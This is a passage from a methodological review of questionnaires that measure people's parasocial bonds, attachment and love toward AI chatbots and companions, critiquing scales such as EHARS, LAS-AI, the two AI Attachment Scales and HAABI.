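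Jonathan Cohen's Parasocial Breakup Scale (2003) asks viewers to imagine that a favourite personality has gone off the air and to rate reactions such as "Feel like I lost a close friend". Scores correlated between .59 and .85 with the strength of the parasocial relationship. The questions about loneliness and sadness are relevant to separation distress, although the answers are only predictions about an imagined loss. They could be useful for AI because companies do withdraw characters and models. The list also includes "Find a different personality to like", and nothing indicates that researchers should reverse-score it, although under Ainsworth's definition, expecting to find a replacement easily is a reason to doubt the attachment.

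### What happens when the figure answers back

Replacing "newscaster" with "chatbot" leaves some questions intact and changes the meaning of others, mainly because chatbots reply and partly because they have no schedule or public life.

| Item | What made it informative for television | What it means for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| "I think my favorite newscaster is like an old friend" | Viewers differ in warmth | Much the same |
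| "I look forward to watching my favorite newscaster on tonight's news" | The viewer has to wait | Most chatbots are available at any hour |
| "I miss seeing my favorite newscaster when he or she is on vacation" | The newsreader is sometimes away | Absence means an outage, an update or a closure |
| "I sometimes make remarks to my favorite newscaster during the newscast" | The newsreader cannot hear | Every user does this |
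| "I would like to meet my favorite newscaster in person" | The newsreader has a body somewhere else | There may be nobody to meet |
| Would read a newspaper story about the newsreader | The newsreader has a public life | A private persona has none, so the story would be about the product |
| "reacted to what I said or did" | The feeling is an illusion | The statement is true |
| "Sometimes, I wish I could ask X for advice" | The viewer cannot ask | The user can ask at any time |

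Perhaps seven of Rubin's 20 items would need only small changes. They concern feeling comfortable as if among friends, seeing the figure as an old friend, seeing the figure as natural and down-to-earth, having company, feeling sorry about the figure's mistakes, comparing ideas, and being less satisfied with a substitute. The first six are mostly about warmth or interest. The substitute item is the most relevant of the seven to attachment, but it is ambiguous for a chatbot unless the researcher says whether "different" means another persona, model or app. A devoted user whose companion has never been unavailable may have nothing to report on the vacation item, so a low rating could reflect reliable service rather than weak attachment.

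Tukachinsky's advice item could lower the scores of people who are attached to an AI. A viewer who wishes she could consult a talk-show host shows some longing for a relationship she cannot have. A woman who asks her AI companion for advice every night has no need to wish for it, so she should disagree with the statement if she reads it literally. Dropping "I wish I could" would not make the item a good measure of attachment, because "I ask X for advice" is also true of people who use a chatbot to plan meals.

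The same difficulty affects a questionnaire by Mina Tsay and Brianna Bodine (2012), which has factors for guidance, desire to meet face to face, intimacy and familiarity. Eight of its 18 items are about guidance, including "I use advice that I learn from my favorite media personality or character". Using a television character's advice suggests that the viewer has taken a fictional or distant person unusually seriously, whereas using a chatbot's advice is ordinary. The accountant who looks up tax rules could agree with most of the guidance items and none of the intimacy ones, so adding up all four factors would overstate her bond with the chatbot.

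Hartmann and Goldhoorn's scale, which measures an illusion of interaction in television viewers, changes the most when given to chatbot users. Television viewers usually agree least with its last item, "reacted to what I said or did", because the person on screen hasn't. Anyone who has sent a chatbot a message and received a relevant answer should agree with it fully, because the chatbot did react. Agreement with "was aware of me" would depend on what the user thinks about machine minds. Two users could have identical conversations, feel equally drawn in, and answer differently because they disagree about whether a machine can be conscious.

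An experiment on the streaming platform Twitch shows how the same questionnaire answer can mean different things. Tim Wulf and colleagues (2021) had a performer thank viewers by username, thank them as a group, or not thank them at all. Viewers thanked by username felt most involved with the performer. In his chapter of Forster's handbook, Hartmann points out that these viewers were right, because the performer had addressed them. Their high scores therefore accurately reflected contact. He thinks the viewers thanked as a group may have had the parasocial experience, because they felt personally involved even though the performer hadn't singled them out. A chatbot addresses almost every user individually, as the performer did with the viewers thanked by username.

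The chatbot being artificial may not explain all of these problems. In *Parasocial interactions with real and virtual influencers*, Stein, Breves and Anders (2022) randomly assigned 179 people to watch a three-minute Twitch recording of either a human streamer or a digitally created one. Overall parasocial responses did not differ significantly. Viewers saw the digital streamer as having a less human mind and as less like themselves, which weakened their response, but another effect in its favour offset this. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two are equal, and most participants were students. Still, the digital streamer posed no obvious problem for the concept of parasocial interaction, because it was broadcasting to viewers in the usual way. A chatbot that replies to one person poses more of a problem, even if it looks less artificial.

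### Children, parents and voice assistants

Young children form strong bonds with characters but cannot fill in a long questionnaire, so researchers often ask their parents. Bond and Calvert published a parents' scale in 2014, based on answers from 146 parents of children up to eight years old. It has three factors: personification (the child thinks the character has thoughts and needs), social realism (the child believes the character is real) and attachment. The three attachment items cover whether the character makes the child feel comfortable, makes the child feel safe, and has a soothing voice. All three are about comfort, which is one part of attachment, and none is about separation or exploration.

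The contents of the factor called "attachment" have also changed, although the number of factors has stayed at three. In *Measuring Young Children's Parasocial Relationships* (Aguiar, Richards and colleagues, 2017), parents' answers again formed three groups, but attachment and personification had merged into one, and the character's humanlike needs formed another. An earlier study by Richards and Calvert had found the same arrangement. This matters for AI because a child may believe that a talking speaker has feelings without going to it for comfort, and a combined score could not distinguish that child from one who does go to it for comfort.

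Richards and Calvert also questioned children aged two to six, who answered by pointing at smiley faces. One question was "How safe does [character] make you feel when you are scared?" This is better than most of the adult items because it asks about fear, and Bowlby held that a frightened child looks for an attachment figure rather than a playmate. A two-year-old's answer may not be very dependable, though, and according to the handbook, the validity of the answers probably depends on each child's language and thinking.

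When Richards and Calvert asked parents and children to name the child's favourite character, fewer than half of the parents named the same one as their child. Parents' scores did help to predict children's scores, so parents were not simply guessing. But if a father is rating his child's bond with Elmo and the child is talking about a cartoon pig, their answers measure different bonds. A household with a single smart speaker might avoid this confusion, though the parent would still have to infer what the child feels.

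*Parent Reports of Young Children's Parasocial Relationships with Conversational Agents* (Hoffman, Owen and Calvert, 2021) applied this approach to assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant. Parents of 92 young children reported that the children talked to the assistants, treated them as lifelike beings with feelings and formed close emotional ties with them. Under the rule of ten respondents per item, 92 parents are enough for a factor analysis of about nine items, fewer than the 12 in Bond and Calvert's scale. The results are an early sign that children respond warmly to these devices, but they are weak evidence for any particular structure of the bond and include no reports from the children themselves.

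Some of the parents' items also change meaning when applied to a device that listens. In Bond and Calvert's second scale, for parasocial interaction, parents rate whether the child thinks the character can hear him or her. This belief is wrong for a television cartoon but right for a smart speaker. The realism items are just as hard to apply. One is that the child knows the character is imaginary, and it is hard to say what a well-informed four-year-old should think about Alexa.

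Blake, Carter and Velloso (2025), in *Are Measures of Children's Parasocial Relationships Ready for Conversational AI?*, reviewed 24 studies published between 1976 and 2024 and found the existing measures poorly suited to children's relationships with conversational AI. Researchers had used the same measures across ages, treated the realism of characters inconsistently and mostly assumed that the relationship was a positive friendship. The last criticism fits a scale by Rosaen and Dibble, who asked children aged 5 to 12 about statements such as "I would invite ____ to my birthday party". A child might agree with that statement about a character she never thinks of when frightened. Another child might rely on a voice at bedtime and also find it bossy or frightening, and a friendship score would miss most of that. Blake and colleagues want measures of a wider range of feelings and relationships,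 and better measures of behaviour.

### Whether "parasocial" is the right word

Researchers disagree about whether any of these scales belong in studies of chatbots because they disagree about whether exchanges with chatbots are parasocial. In Forster's handbook, Hartmann argues that they are not, for two reasons. Horton and Wohl's concept includes the absence of real reciprocity, and a chatbot does respond to its user. Other fields also already study why people see minds in machines and how they interact with them, so calling all of that parasocial would make the term too broad to explain much. In the same volume, David Giles argues against classifying experiences as either social or parasocial, since social relationships can have parasocial elements and parasocial relationships can have social ones.

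Liu (2025), in *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?*, reviewed how researchers had applied the concept of parasocial interaction to AI and found that they tended to misconstrue it, treating it as a matter of reciprocity and sociability because the agents had become more interactive. Liu asks researchers to keep the term within its intended boundaries, not to give it up.

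Banks, who later wrote a scale for AI companions, objects to the word "parasocial" for a different reason: she thinks it makes the relationship sound unreal. She calls the interaction "operationally actual and social" because the person and the machine each produce messages, receive them and make sense of them in their own way. She argues that the relational dynamics aren't synthetic even though one party is. Messages clearly pass in both directions, but whether a machine "makes sense" of them is more contentious, and whether the interaction is "social" may depend on it.

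Other papers keep the term "parasocial". *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) acknowledges Liu's warning but retains the term "deliberately and without apology", because the paper builds on decades of research published under that name. That is a good reason to cite the research, but not to reuse its questionnaires unchanged. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) also extends the parasocial framework to AI companions, while noting that, unlike television personalities, they can "talk back".

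A stronger reason for keeping the word "parasocial" is that a relationship with an AI may still be one-sided, because the AI can answer the user but may not be able to return affection. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of people who role-play with chatbots, comes close to this argument. It holds that responsive, adaptive characters can create an "illusion of reciprocity", which may make the relationship more potent than a traditional parasocial one. Some users in the study reported missing real-life engagements to spend more time on the site.

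Unequal feeling is not usually enough to make a relationship parasocial. If a man writes for years to a woman who answers politely but feels nothing for him, we would call that unrequited love. Those who call attachment to chatbots parasocial can reply that the woman could have loved him back and that a chatbot never could. That reply relies on a claim about AI minds that no user questionnaire can test. Hartmann allows that an audience may have a parasocial experience of intimacy when they wrongly believe that an online performer shares it, but he applies this to human performers and excludes chatbots.

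Researchers can at least measure whether users think the feeling is mutual. Julius Riles and Kelly Adams did something similar for media figures in 2021, using statements such as "This person cares about their fans". Among students rating a favourite figure, agreement correlated .41 with the strength of the parasocial relationship, so the two were related but far from identical. A companion has no fans, so the statement would have to become "Rowan cares about me". Ines might reject it and still go to Rowan first whenever she is frightened. Attachment can be one-sided, so researchers would learn from her answer what she believes about Rowan, but not whether she is attached to him.

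## Questionnaires made for human partners and reworded for AI

Questionnaires about couples are written for people whose partners have feelings, can leave, and can receive gifts. Researchers adapting them for chatbots often start by replacing "my partner" with "AI", but some items then stop making sense. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Love Toward AI*, criticise earlier studies for keeping items about exchanging gifts and visiting each other's homes.

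Respondents notice items that sound odd when reworded for AI, and researchers can drop them. Items that still read naturally cause more trouble, because their meaning can change without anyone noticing. "I prefer not to show a partner how I feel deep down" comes from the Experiences in Close Relationships scale, a widely used measure of attachment style. *OCB-Work-Family Facilitation*, a study that used the scale, reports that half of its 36 items measure anxiety and half measure avoidance. A woman who agrees with this item about her husband is holding something back in a relationship where most people expect to confide. If she agrees with it about "AI", she may only mean that she uses it for spreadsheets, or that she doesn't want a company to store her secrets.

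Rewriting an item more thoroughly can create a different problem by changing what the item measures. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) adapted a scale of online social support, changing "People online show concern for me" to "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for". The item now asks about the user's feelings instead of other people's behaviour, and a student can agree with it without believing that anything is concerned for her. Hu warns that this is not a minor change of wording and does not treat the scores as a measure of support from people. The new wording avoids the dubious claim that software shows concern, but scores on the two versions are no longer comparable.

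Most of these difficulties appear in the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS), which Yang and Oshio (2025) introduced in *Using Attachment Theory to Conceptualize and Measure the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships*. Its three studies are worth examining closely because other researchers already use EHARS to check their own scales.

### Whom people turn to

Yang and Oshio first tested whether AI serves any attachment functions, which they considered a precondition for measuring attachment style towards it. In April 2024 they recruited 56 Chinese adults, with an average age of 24, who had used AI. They adapted the WHOTO ("who to turn to") questionnaire, which Chris Fraley and Keith Davis had revised in 1997 from Cindy Hazan's earlier measure. The questionnaire has two items each for proximity, safe haven and secure base.

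In the original questionnaire, respondents name a person, such as the one "you want to be with when you are feeling upset or down", so choosing a mother ranks her above a husband or a best friend. In the AI version, respondents answer yes or no to whether AI is "included among" those they want to be with, so a yes does not mean that they rank AI above anyone.

| Function | Is AI among those you... | Yes, out of 56 |
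|---|---|---|
| Proximity | most like to spend time with | 13 (23%) |
| Proximity | don't like to be away from | 25 (45%) |
| Safe haven | want to be with when upset or down | 11 (20%) |
| Safe haven | would count on for advice | 42 (75%) |
| Secure base | would want to tell first about an achievement | 9 (16%) |
| Secure base | can always count on | 22 (39%) |

Yang and Oshio counted an attachment function as present if a participant said yes to either of its items. They reported that 52% of participants sought proximity to AI, 77% used it as a safe haven and 75% used it as a secure base.

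Of the 43 people (77% of 56) classified as using AI as a safe haven, 42 said they would count on it for advice. The question about wanting to be with AI when upset added only one person. Among people, asking for advice is a reasonable sign of a safe haven because we tend to take our troubles to those we trust, but an accountant who uses AI to look up tax rules would also say they count on it for advice.

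The reported secure-base figure of 75% cannot be right. Nine people said yes to one item and 22 to the other, so the share who said yes to at least one must be between 39% (if all nine were among the 22) and 55% (if no one said yes to both). The 75% matches the result for the advice item, which may point to a copying error, but the paper does not explain it. Also, neither item is about exploring with more confidence. A person can "always count on" a good dictionary without it serving as a secure base.

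Finding AI useful is least likely to explain a yes to the items about spending time with it, wanting it when upset and telling it good news first. At most nine of the 56 people said yes to all three, so the pilot found many people who ask AI for advice but few who might be attached to it. Yang and Oshio presented the pilot as a search for trends in a small sample, and they needed only some sign of attachment functions to justify the next step.

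### From twenty items to seven

For the second pilot, Yang and Oshio assembled 20 items, ten on anxiety towards AI and ten on avoidance. They drew on the Experiences in Close Relationships scale, a shorter version of it for specific relationships, and a questionnaire about pets. They also wrote items from respondents' comments, such as a worry about becoming dependent on AI. Sixty-three people rated the items from 1 to 7, and seven items remained after an exploratory factor analysis.

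The four anxiety items are about needing affection from AI to feel accepted, asking it to express intimacy and commitment, asking it to show more feeling, and wishing its feelings were as strong as one's own. The three avoidance items are about not showing AI one's deep feelings, feeling uncomfortable opening up to it, and preferring not to be too close to it.

Sixty-three people for 20 items is about three per item, well below the ten that Banks used as a rule of thumb. Yang and Oshio cite research showing that fewer than 50 people can be enough when items load strongly on a small number of factors. That defence is stronger for the anxiety items, whose loadings ranged from .76 to .91, than for the avoidance items, whose loadings were .96, .56 and .47. None of the items from users' comments were kept. Yang and Oshio had argued that measures for people and pets miss what is distinctive about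 AI, but all seven remaining items come from such measures.

The formal study followed in May 2024, with 242 new participants. In a confirmatory factor analysis, a model with one factor for each of the two groups of items reproduced the correlations between the items very well, with a comparative fit index of .992 (1 is perfect) and an error index of .028 (0 is perfect). But four items about wanting affection and three about keeping one's distance would probably form two groups whatever the target was. Good fit for AI alone is therefore weak evidence for Yang and Oshio's suggestion that common structures may underlie relationships with people, pets and AI.

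Other results were less consistent. Cronbach's alpha for the anxiety items fell from .90 in the pilot to .69. Anxiety and avoidance correlated at .29 in the factor model, but their scores correlated at −.17, and the paper does not explain why the signs differ. When 108 people answered again a month later, their new scores on each subscale correlated at .69 with their earlier ones. That is reasonable stability, but it does not show that the scores measure attachment, because a settled habit of not confiding in software would also be stable.

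The average anxiety score was 2.26 out of 7. Most people disagreed with most of the anxiety items, so the scale largely measured how strongly they disagreed.

Yang and Oshio also predicted how the scores would relate to other measures. People with more anxiety towards AI had lower self-esteem (−.24), as predicted, but they did not use AI more often (−.03), contrary to prediction. More avoidant people used AI less (−.18) and had a less favourable attitude to it (−.19), also as predicted. Those two correlations would be much the same if the avoidance items simply measured dislike of AI.

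### What a correlation of .17 can show

If EHARS measures attachment style, people who are anxious in human relationships might also be anxious with AI. Yang and Oshio expected some carry-over, though they noted that research on pets had not always found it. The correlation was .17 between the two kinds of anxiety and .00 between the two kinds of avoidance.

Random error in either questionnaire weakens a correlation. The standard correction for unreliability estimates what the correlation would have been without that error:

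corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

Alpha was .69 for anxiety towards AI and .77 for anxiety towards people, so correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the two measures from .17 to about .23 (.17 / √(.69 × .77)). Their shared variance, which is the square of the correlation, rises from 3% to 5%.

Imperfect reliability doesn't explain the low correlation between the two questionnaires. If they measured exactly the same anxiety, the observed correlation would still have been about .73. Chance variation in a sample of 242 doesn't explain it either, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about .05 to .29 before correcting for unreliability and from .06 to .40 after. Most of what the anxiety items for AI measure is therefore not the anxiety that the same people report about human relationships.

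Some people in the sample may still have been attached to an AI. Attachment style varies between relationships, so a man may be anxious with his wife and relaxed with his brother. Yang and Oshio cite a review that found a moderate link between anxiety towards people and towards pets, and a weak one for avoidance. These findings make some carry-over from people to AI plausible, but they don't establish how strongly a valid AI scale must correlate with a scale of attachment to people.

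The corrected correlation of .23 also does not show that the small overlap is attachment. Self-esteem correlated −.24 with anxiety towards AI and −.30 with anxiety towards people. Holding self-esteem constant reduces the original correlation between the two kinds of anxiety from .17 to about .11. This may remove too much, because attachment theory treats a poor view of oneself as part of anxiety. The correction that produced .23 also assumes that errors in the two questionnaires are unrelated, but people who tend to agree with statements will do so on both.

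It is also unclear which human relationships the comparison covers. Yang and Oshio describe the second questionnaire as a measure of attachment to people in general, but the sample items they quote are about "my dating partner".

### Feelings and abandonment

An item can contain an assumption that respondents have no way to reject. For example, to wish that an AI's feelings were as strong as your own, you must have feelings for it and be willing to talk as though it has feelings too. People who disagree with this item would get the same low score whether they have no feelings for the AI, think it already loves them as much as they love it, or love it but have no wish for software to love them back.

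Users do not always have settled beliefs about whether an AI is conscious. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 Chinese adults with emotional ties to AI. Twenty-one spoke of the AI as having a consciousness of its own, and 14 acknowledged, often in the same discussions, that it is a program. Someone who holds both views might answer a questionnaire item differently depending on whether she is thinking about last night's conversation or about how chatbots work.

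The two items about asking have a simpler flaw. A novelist who wants warmer dialogue could truthfully agree with "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection". Ines might disagree because Rowan is affectionate without being asked. Her low score would then reflect the product's behavior, and it would fall further if the company made its characters more affectionate.

The scale has no items about fear of abandonment, which is central to attachment anxiety in questionnaires about people, with items such as "I'm afraid that this person may abandon me". Yang and Oshio defend the omission, arguing that people seldom fear an AI will abandon them because it is always available and cannot choose to leave. They instead describe anxiety towards AI as a need for emotional reassurance combined with a fear of inadequate responses. But the four anxiety items measure only the wish for affection, and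 none mentions fear or worry of any kind.

The argument about availability is also weaker now. An AI may not reject anyone, but companies withdraw characters and replace models, as users on RedNote found in 2026. In the interviews by Chen and colleagues, 33 of the 52 people described distress when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory. Yang and Oshio could correctly reply that fearing a shutdown is different from fearing rejection, since a worry that an update will erase Rowan is closer to separation distress than to anxious attachment style. But separation distress is one of the four markers of attachment, and EHARS has no item on it.

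### A measure of style read as a measure of strength

EHARS describes how people behave towards AI. It was not designed to show whether they have a bond with it, and in human relationships the two can differ a good deal. *Are one's attachment avoidance toward a particular person and his/her placement* compared young Czech adults' attachment styles towards four people with each person's place in their "attachment hierarchy", meaning how much they relied on that person as an attachment figure. Anxiety correlated only weakly with place in the hierarchy, from −.10 for a friend to −.27 for a father. Avoidance correlated more strongly, from −.43 to −.60, so people tended to be less avoidant towards those they relied on more.

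By analogy, a high anxiety score on EHARS would be a poor indicator of how important the AI is to someone. A low avoidance score might be a better one. But the analogy only works for people who already have a relationship with the AI. The Czech participants who felt uncomfortable opening up to their mothers still had mothers, whereas someone who feels uncomfortable opening up to AI may have no relationship with it.

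Later studies have nevertheless used these questions to measure the strength of attachment. *Beyond Overlap* (He, Lee and Yao, 2026) treated all seven EHARS items as one measure of "AI attachment". A single total is difficult to interpret. If a researcher adds the avoidance items as written, wanting to keep AI at a distance raises a person's attachment score. Reverse-scoring those items fixes this, but the total then combines a need for reassurance with comfort with confiding, which theory treats as separate dimensions.

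Lan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use*, adapted the Experiences in Close Relationships framework to measure "emotional bonding" with AI study tools among 538 Chinese students. Their five attachment items were barely distinguishable from their trust items. The two scales scored .893 on an index where 1 means that they are statistically indistinguishable. Lan and colleagues accepted anything below .90, but the pair would have failed the stricter limit of .85 that He and colleagues used. Trust in a reliable study aid could easily explain a student's scores on both scales.

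Press coverage claimed more than the EHARS study did. Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?* has the subtitle "How we're forming emotional bonds with AI". Asianet Newsable introduced EHARS as a tool "to Measure Emotional Attachment to AI" and described it as measuring bonding and dependency. Yang and Oshio had written that it can be "hasty" to assume attachment between humans and AI. *Attachment Theory* (2025), Waseda University's press release about their paper, said more plainly that the findings "do not mean that humans are currently forming genuine emotional attachments to AI". But the release may have encouraged the headlines, since it reported that nearly 75% of participants turned to AI for advice and 39% found it dependable, and left out the 20% who wanted it when upset and the 16% who would tell it good news first.

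### Love attitudes towards AI

Li and colleagues wrote new items because they thought simple rewording had failed, but kept the categories of a theory about human love. John Alan Lee proposed in 1973 that people love in six styles: Eros (passionate), Ludus (playful), Storge (friendly), Mania (obsessive), Agape (selfless) and Pragma (practical). Clyde and Susan Hendrick turned the theory into a questionnaire in 1986. For the Love Attitudes Scale toward AI (LAS-AI), Li and colleagues wrote 51 items and kept 24, four for each style. They tested the items on three samples in China, 899 people in all, and the six-factor model fitted well.

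Two of the love styles kept their names but changed in content. After pilot studies, Li and colleagues removed passion and excitement from Eros, and its four items now concern how attractive the AI lover is. Pragma, which for human partners includes having a suitable family and education, now covers how much help the AI can give.

The change to Eros affects the paper's conclusions. In the third sample, of 205 people, Eros scores correlated only .28 with a separate measure of passion towards AI, compared with .76 for Storge, the friendly style, and .60 for Agape. Eros is named after passionate love, but the scale is therefore a poor measure of passion. Yet Li and colleagues infer from high Eros scores that people seek passionate relationships with AI. Their data support the narrower claim that people care about an AI lover's looks. Users whose companion exists only as text would have almost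 nothing to rate on the Eros scale.

Answers to the Mania items depend on what the respondent takes the AI lover to be. One item describes feeling lost on realising that it "is also responding to other users". The underlying model talks to a great many people, but if Ines thinks of her lover as Rowan, who talks only to her, she could be intensely possessive and still disagree with the item because she believes she has no rivals.

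Only 341 of the 899 respondents reported ever having had an AI lover, and Li and colleagues asked the rest to imagine a relationship with one. The Hendricks' questionnaire also allows imagined answers, but it asks about human romance, and most adults have seen enough of that to know roughly what it involves. In the second sample, 199 of 311 people imagined the relationship. They scored higher on playful and obsessive love than people with experience, who scored higher on passionate, friendship-based and selfless love (Eros, Storge and Agape). Li and colleagues count these differences as evidence for the scale, because it can tell the two groups apart. But the differences also suggest that people imagine these relationships wrongly, which is a reason not to build the scale from both kinds of answer.

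LAS-AI is not presented as a measure of attachment, and a high score should not be used as a proxy for attachment. The Storge items come closest to measuring it, since they cover confiding in the AI lover and feeling at ease with it, but no item in the scale covers turning to the AI when upset or grieving its loss.

### The overlapping circles

The Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, which Arthur Aron and colleagues published in 1992, consists of seven pairs of circles that range from barely touching to almost completely overlapping. In each pair, one circle represents the respondent and the other represents the other person. Respondents pick the pair that best represents the relationship, so there is no wording about feelings or gifts to adapt. The scale is based on the idea that people in a close relationship come to treat a partner's resources, perspectives and identity as partly their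 own.

Researchers can easily relabel the second circle, but the label affects what the answers mean. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) asked people how they felt at that moment towards their own AI companion, so the circle stood for something fairly specific. He and colleagues labelled the circles "me" and "AI". Their 195 Chinese university students, who needed only to have used AI, averaged 4.80 out of 7. Interpreted in the usual way, that score would suggest that ordinary students feel considerable closeness to AI in general.

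The way people interpreted the picture is a better explanation. He and colleagues interviewed ten participants about four pictorial items: the original overlap and three others showing distance, centrality and size. The distance picture made participants think of intimacy and how accessible AI was, while the overlap picture made them think of AI as part of their own thinking. The researchers welcomed this result because they wanted to measure how far people include AI in the self, which they distinguish from attachment. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to measure closeness, because people can read the same circles as intimacy when rating a husband and as shared thinking when rating a chatbot.

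Overlap also explained more of the differences in students' confidence in using AI (16%) and dependence on chatbots (13%) than in their EHARS scores (9%). These gaps are modest, and EHARS is itself a doubtful standard. Still, a student who drafts every essay with an AI could choose heavily overlapping circles without feeling any affection for it.

He and colleagues combined the four pictures into one scale, with an alpha of .82. This fixes a technical weakness of the original, which has only one item and so has no internal consistency to calculate. But we still don't know what the overlap means to a particular respondent. A follow-up question could help, such as whether the person was thinking of how close they feel to the AI or how much of their work it does.

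### Comparing a partner with an AI

Claims that people feel as close to AI as to a friend, or more anxious about it than about a partner, require measurement invariance between the human and AI versions of a questionnaire. EHARS and the human questionnaire that Yang and Oshio gave alongside it cannot meet this requirement for anxiety because they share no anxiety items. The EHARS items are about wanting affection, while those in the human questionnaire are about being abandoned or not cared for.

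A fair test would use the same items for a partner and an AI. All seven EHARS items still make sense when they are reworded to refer to "my partner" again. The same people could answer both versions in random order, with the partner and the AI named in each item. They would need to have a partner and an AI they talk to regularly. In a sample like Yang and Oshio's, where most people rejected the anxiety items for AI, the answers would vary too little to compare. Because each person answers every item twice, the statistical model should account for reactions to the wording itself, such as a dislike of the word "intimacy".

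The loadings might then differ. An anxious woman with a reserved husband may often ask him to show more affection, so her answers to an item about asking for affection would rise steeply with her anxiety. If her companion app offers affection unprompted, she has little reason to ask, and the same anxiety would raise her answer less. The intercepts of the avoidance items might also differ, because someone entirely comfortable with closeness may still not want to tell her secrets to a company's software. Researchers can sometimes let one or two faulty items differ between targets and base the comparison on the rest, but with three avoidance items, that would leave only one or two.

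No published study seems to have tested whether any of the questionnaires in this section works the same way for human and AI partners. He and colleagues tested whether their pictures worked the same way for men and women, and Hu tested whether the support scale worked the same way over one semester. Both found adequate invariance, but they tested only the AI version. *Character style and relational judgments in human–AI romance* used the same items on trust, intimacy, passion and commitment for AI-generated characters and real people. Such data could be used to test invariance between the two, although the participants were judging strangers after a brief exposure and had no bond with either.

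Researchers cannot test the single pair of circles by comparing factor loadings, because it is only one item. They could test the four pictures from He and colleagues this way if the same people used them to describe both a friend and an AI.

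## Questionnaires written for AI from the start

Researchers who write their own questions can leave out gifts and home visits and ask about software updates instead. Several teams have done this since 2025, and at least three of them thought they were filling a gap. Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2025), in *Attachment to artificial intelligence*, call their scale the first validated measure of attachment to AI. Cheng and Yu wrote that no validated scale with several dimensions existed, and Chen and colleagues wrote that no existing scale captured the structure and intensity of the bond from the user's point of view. New items avoid the awkwardness of borrowed ones, but they can still measure usefulness rather than attachment. Teams working separately have also used the same name for different things.

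### Two AI Attachment Scales

Kasturiratna and Hartanto's questionnaire and Cheng and Yu's are both called the AI Attachment Scale. Each has 15 items and three factors, so a reader could easily take them for the same instrument.

Kasturiratna and Hartanto ran five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. Their three factors are emotional closeness (feeling connected to AI and comfortable with it), social substitution (relying on AI to meet social and emotional needs) and normative regard (treating AI with care and politeness). They report stable scores on retesting and evidence of convergent and discriminant validity. Cheng and Yu found a different set of three factors in the answers of 531 people: emotional support, separation distress and secure base. They confirmed this grouping in a second study of 375 people.

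Cheng and Yu's factors correspond closely to three of the four markers of attachment. The first two of Kasturiratna and Hartanto's factors overlap with the safe haven, but none of their factors is named for loss or for exploring with confidence. Suppose Ines would be distraught if Rowan, her AI companion, vanished, but has plenty of friends and is curt with him when she is busy. She would score high on separation distress and low on social substitution and normative regard. A man who lives alone, chats to any AI for company and thanks it for every recipe might show the opposite pattern. Two papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which person is more attached to AI, even though both used an "AI Attachment Scale".

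In a student poster, Broderick praised the thoroughness of Kasturiratna and Hartanto's work but objected that their items rest on theories of attachment to pets, which Broderick considers a different construct. The objection has some force because owners feed, walk and protect their animals, so a questionnaire based on pets is likely to mix caregiving with attachment. This may be why theirs includes normative regard. People who type "please" to every chatbot out of habit could score higher without being attached to any of them.

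But an item's origin doesn't determine whether it is valid. An item first written about a dog could still measure a bond with an AI, if the bond is what makes people agree with it. Broderick also proposes comparing the scale with people's intention to keep using AI and their risk of addiction to it. Neither comparison would answer the objection, because both measures should rise with usefulness or dependence as well as with attachment. It would be better to check whether people with high normative regard are also upset when a particular AI is gone.

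### A scale built from interviews

Chen and colleagues developed the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) to measure the emotional connection people form with an AI that matters to them psychologically and is not merely functional. They picked out 477 passages from their interviews with 52 emotionally involved users, grouped them into 48 themes and wrote 51 items, 49 of which were kept after a review by three experts.

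They gave the items to 673 Chinese users, most of whom mainly used general assistants. Of these, 199 described their AI as a tool or assistant, and 474 as a confidant, friend, romantic partner or family member. The factor analyses used only the 474, with half the group for finding a structure and the other half for testing it. Twenty items remained, five for each of four factors:

- Emotional realism is the belief that the connection is mutual and that the AI's care is genuine.
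- Separation anxiety is distress at losing the AI or its memory of the user.
- Emotional investment covers confiding in the AI, sharing daily life with it and comforting it.
- Romantic intimacy covers affection, sexual conversation and fantasies of meeting the AI's character in real life.

The separation items are the clearest gain from starting with interviews. One is about being heartbroken if a system update left the AI unable to recognise the user, which a questionnaire about human partners would have no reason to include. But another item in the same factor is about getting angry or upset when the AI fails to understand. Someone frustrated by a chatbot's help with a spreadsheet formula could agree with that without being attached to it.

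The emotional investment factor includes a good safe-haven item, about sharing one's feelings with the AI when in distress. The four factors together explained only 24% of the variance in answers to it, the lowest share for any of the 20 items. Chen and colleagues kept it because the theory required it. This was sensible, since dropping it would have made the scale tidier but less relevant to attachment. Two of the factor's other four items are about soothing the AI when it seems upset, which measures caregiving rather than attachment. No item covers a secure base.

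As evidence of validity, Chen and colleagues report that scores averaged 2.23 out of 5 among people who saw the AI as a tool or assistant, 3.59 among those who saw it as a confidant, and 4.17 among those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative. Group membership accounted for 62% of the variance. The difference is large, but the evidence is partly circular, because people who have just described an AI as their lover will probably also agree that they enjoy intimate interactions with it.

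The usage results are less circular. Scores correlated .44 with the proportion of conversations that were emotional and .27 with daily time spent, so the scale measures more than heavy use. But Chen and colleagues did not measure usefulness or trust, so they could not test whether the scores reflect attachment rather than either of those.

### Putting the companion's name in the question

Chen and colleagues' respondents chose an AI before answering, but the items refer only to "the AI". In Banks's survey, participants typed their companion's name and the software inserted it into every item, so Ines would have rated statements beginning "My connection with Rowan ...". Participants also said which platform the companion ran on, when they had created it and what role it played in their lives, and they pasted in two conversations with it.

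Inserting the name gives each respondent one target and reminds them of it, which matters because participants had 1.67 companions on average, and one had 26. But the name alone doesn't show what kind of thing it refers to. About three quarters of the named companions ran on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, a fifth on companion apps and the rest on social media platforms. If a respondent typed "ChatGPT", the statement "My connection with ChatGPT is collaborative" could be about a character or a product.

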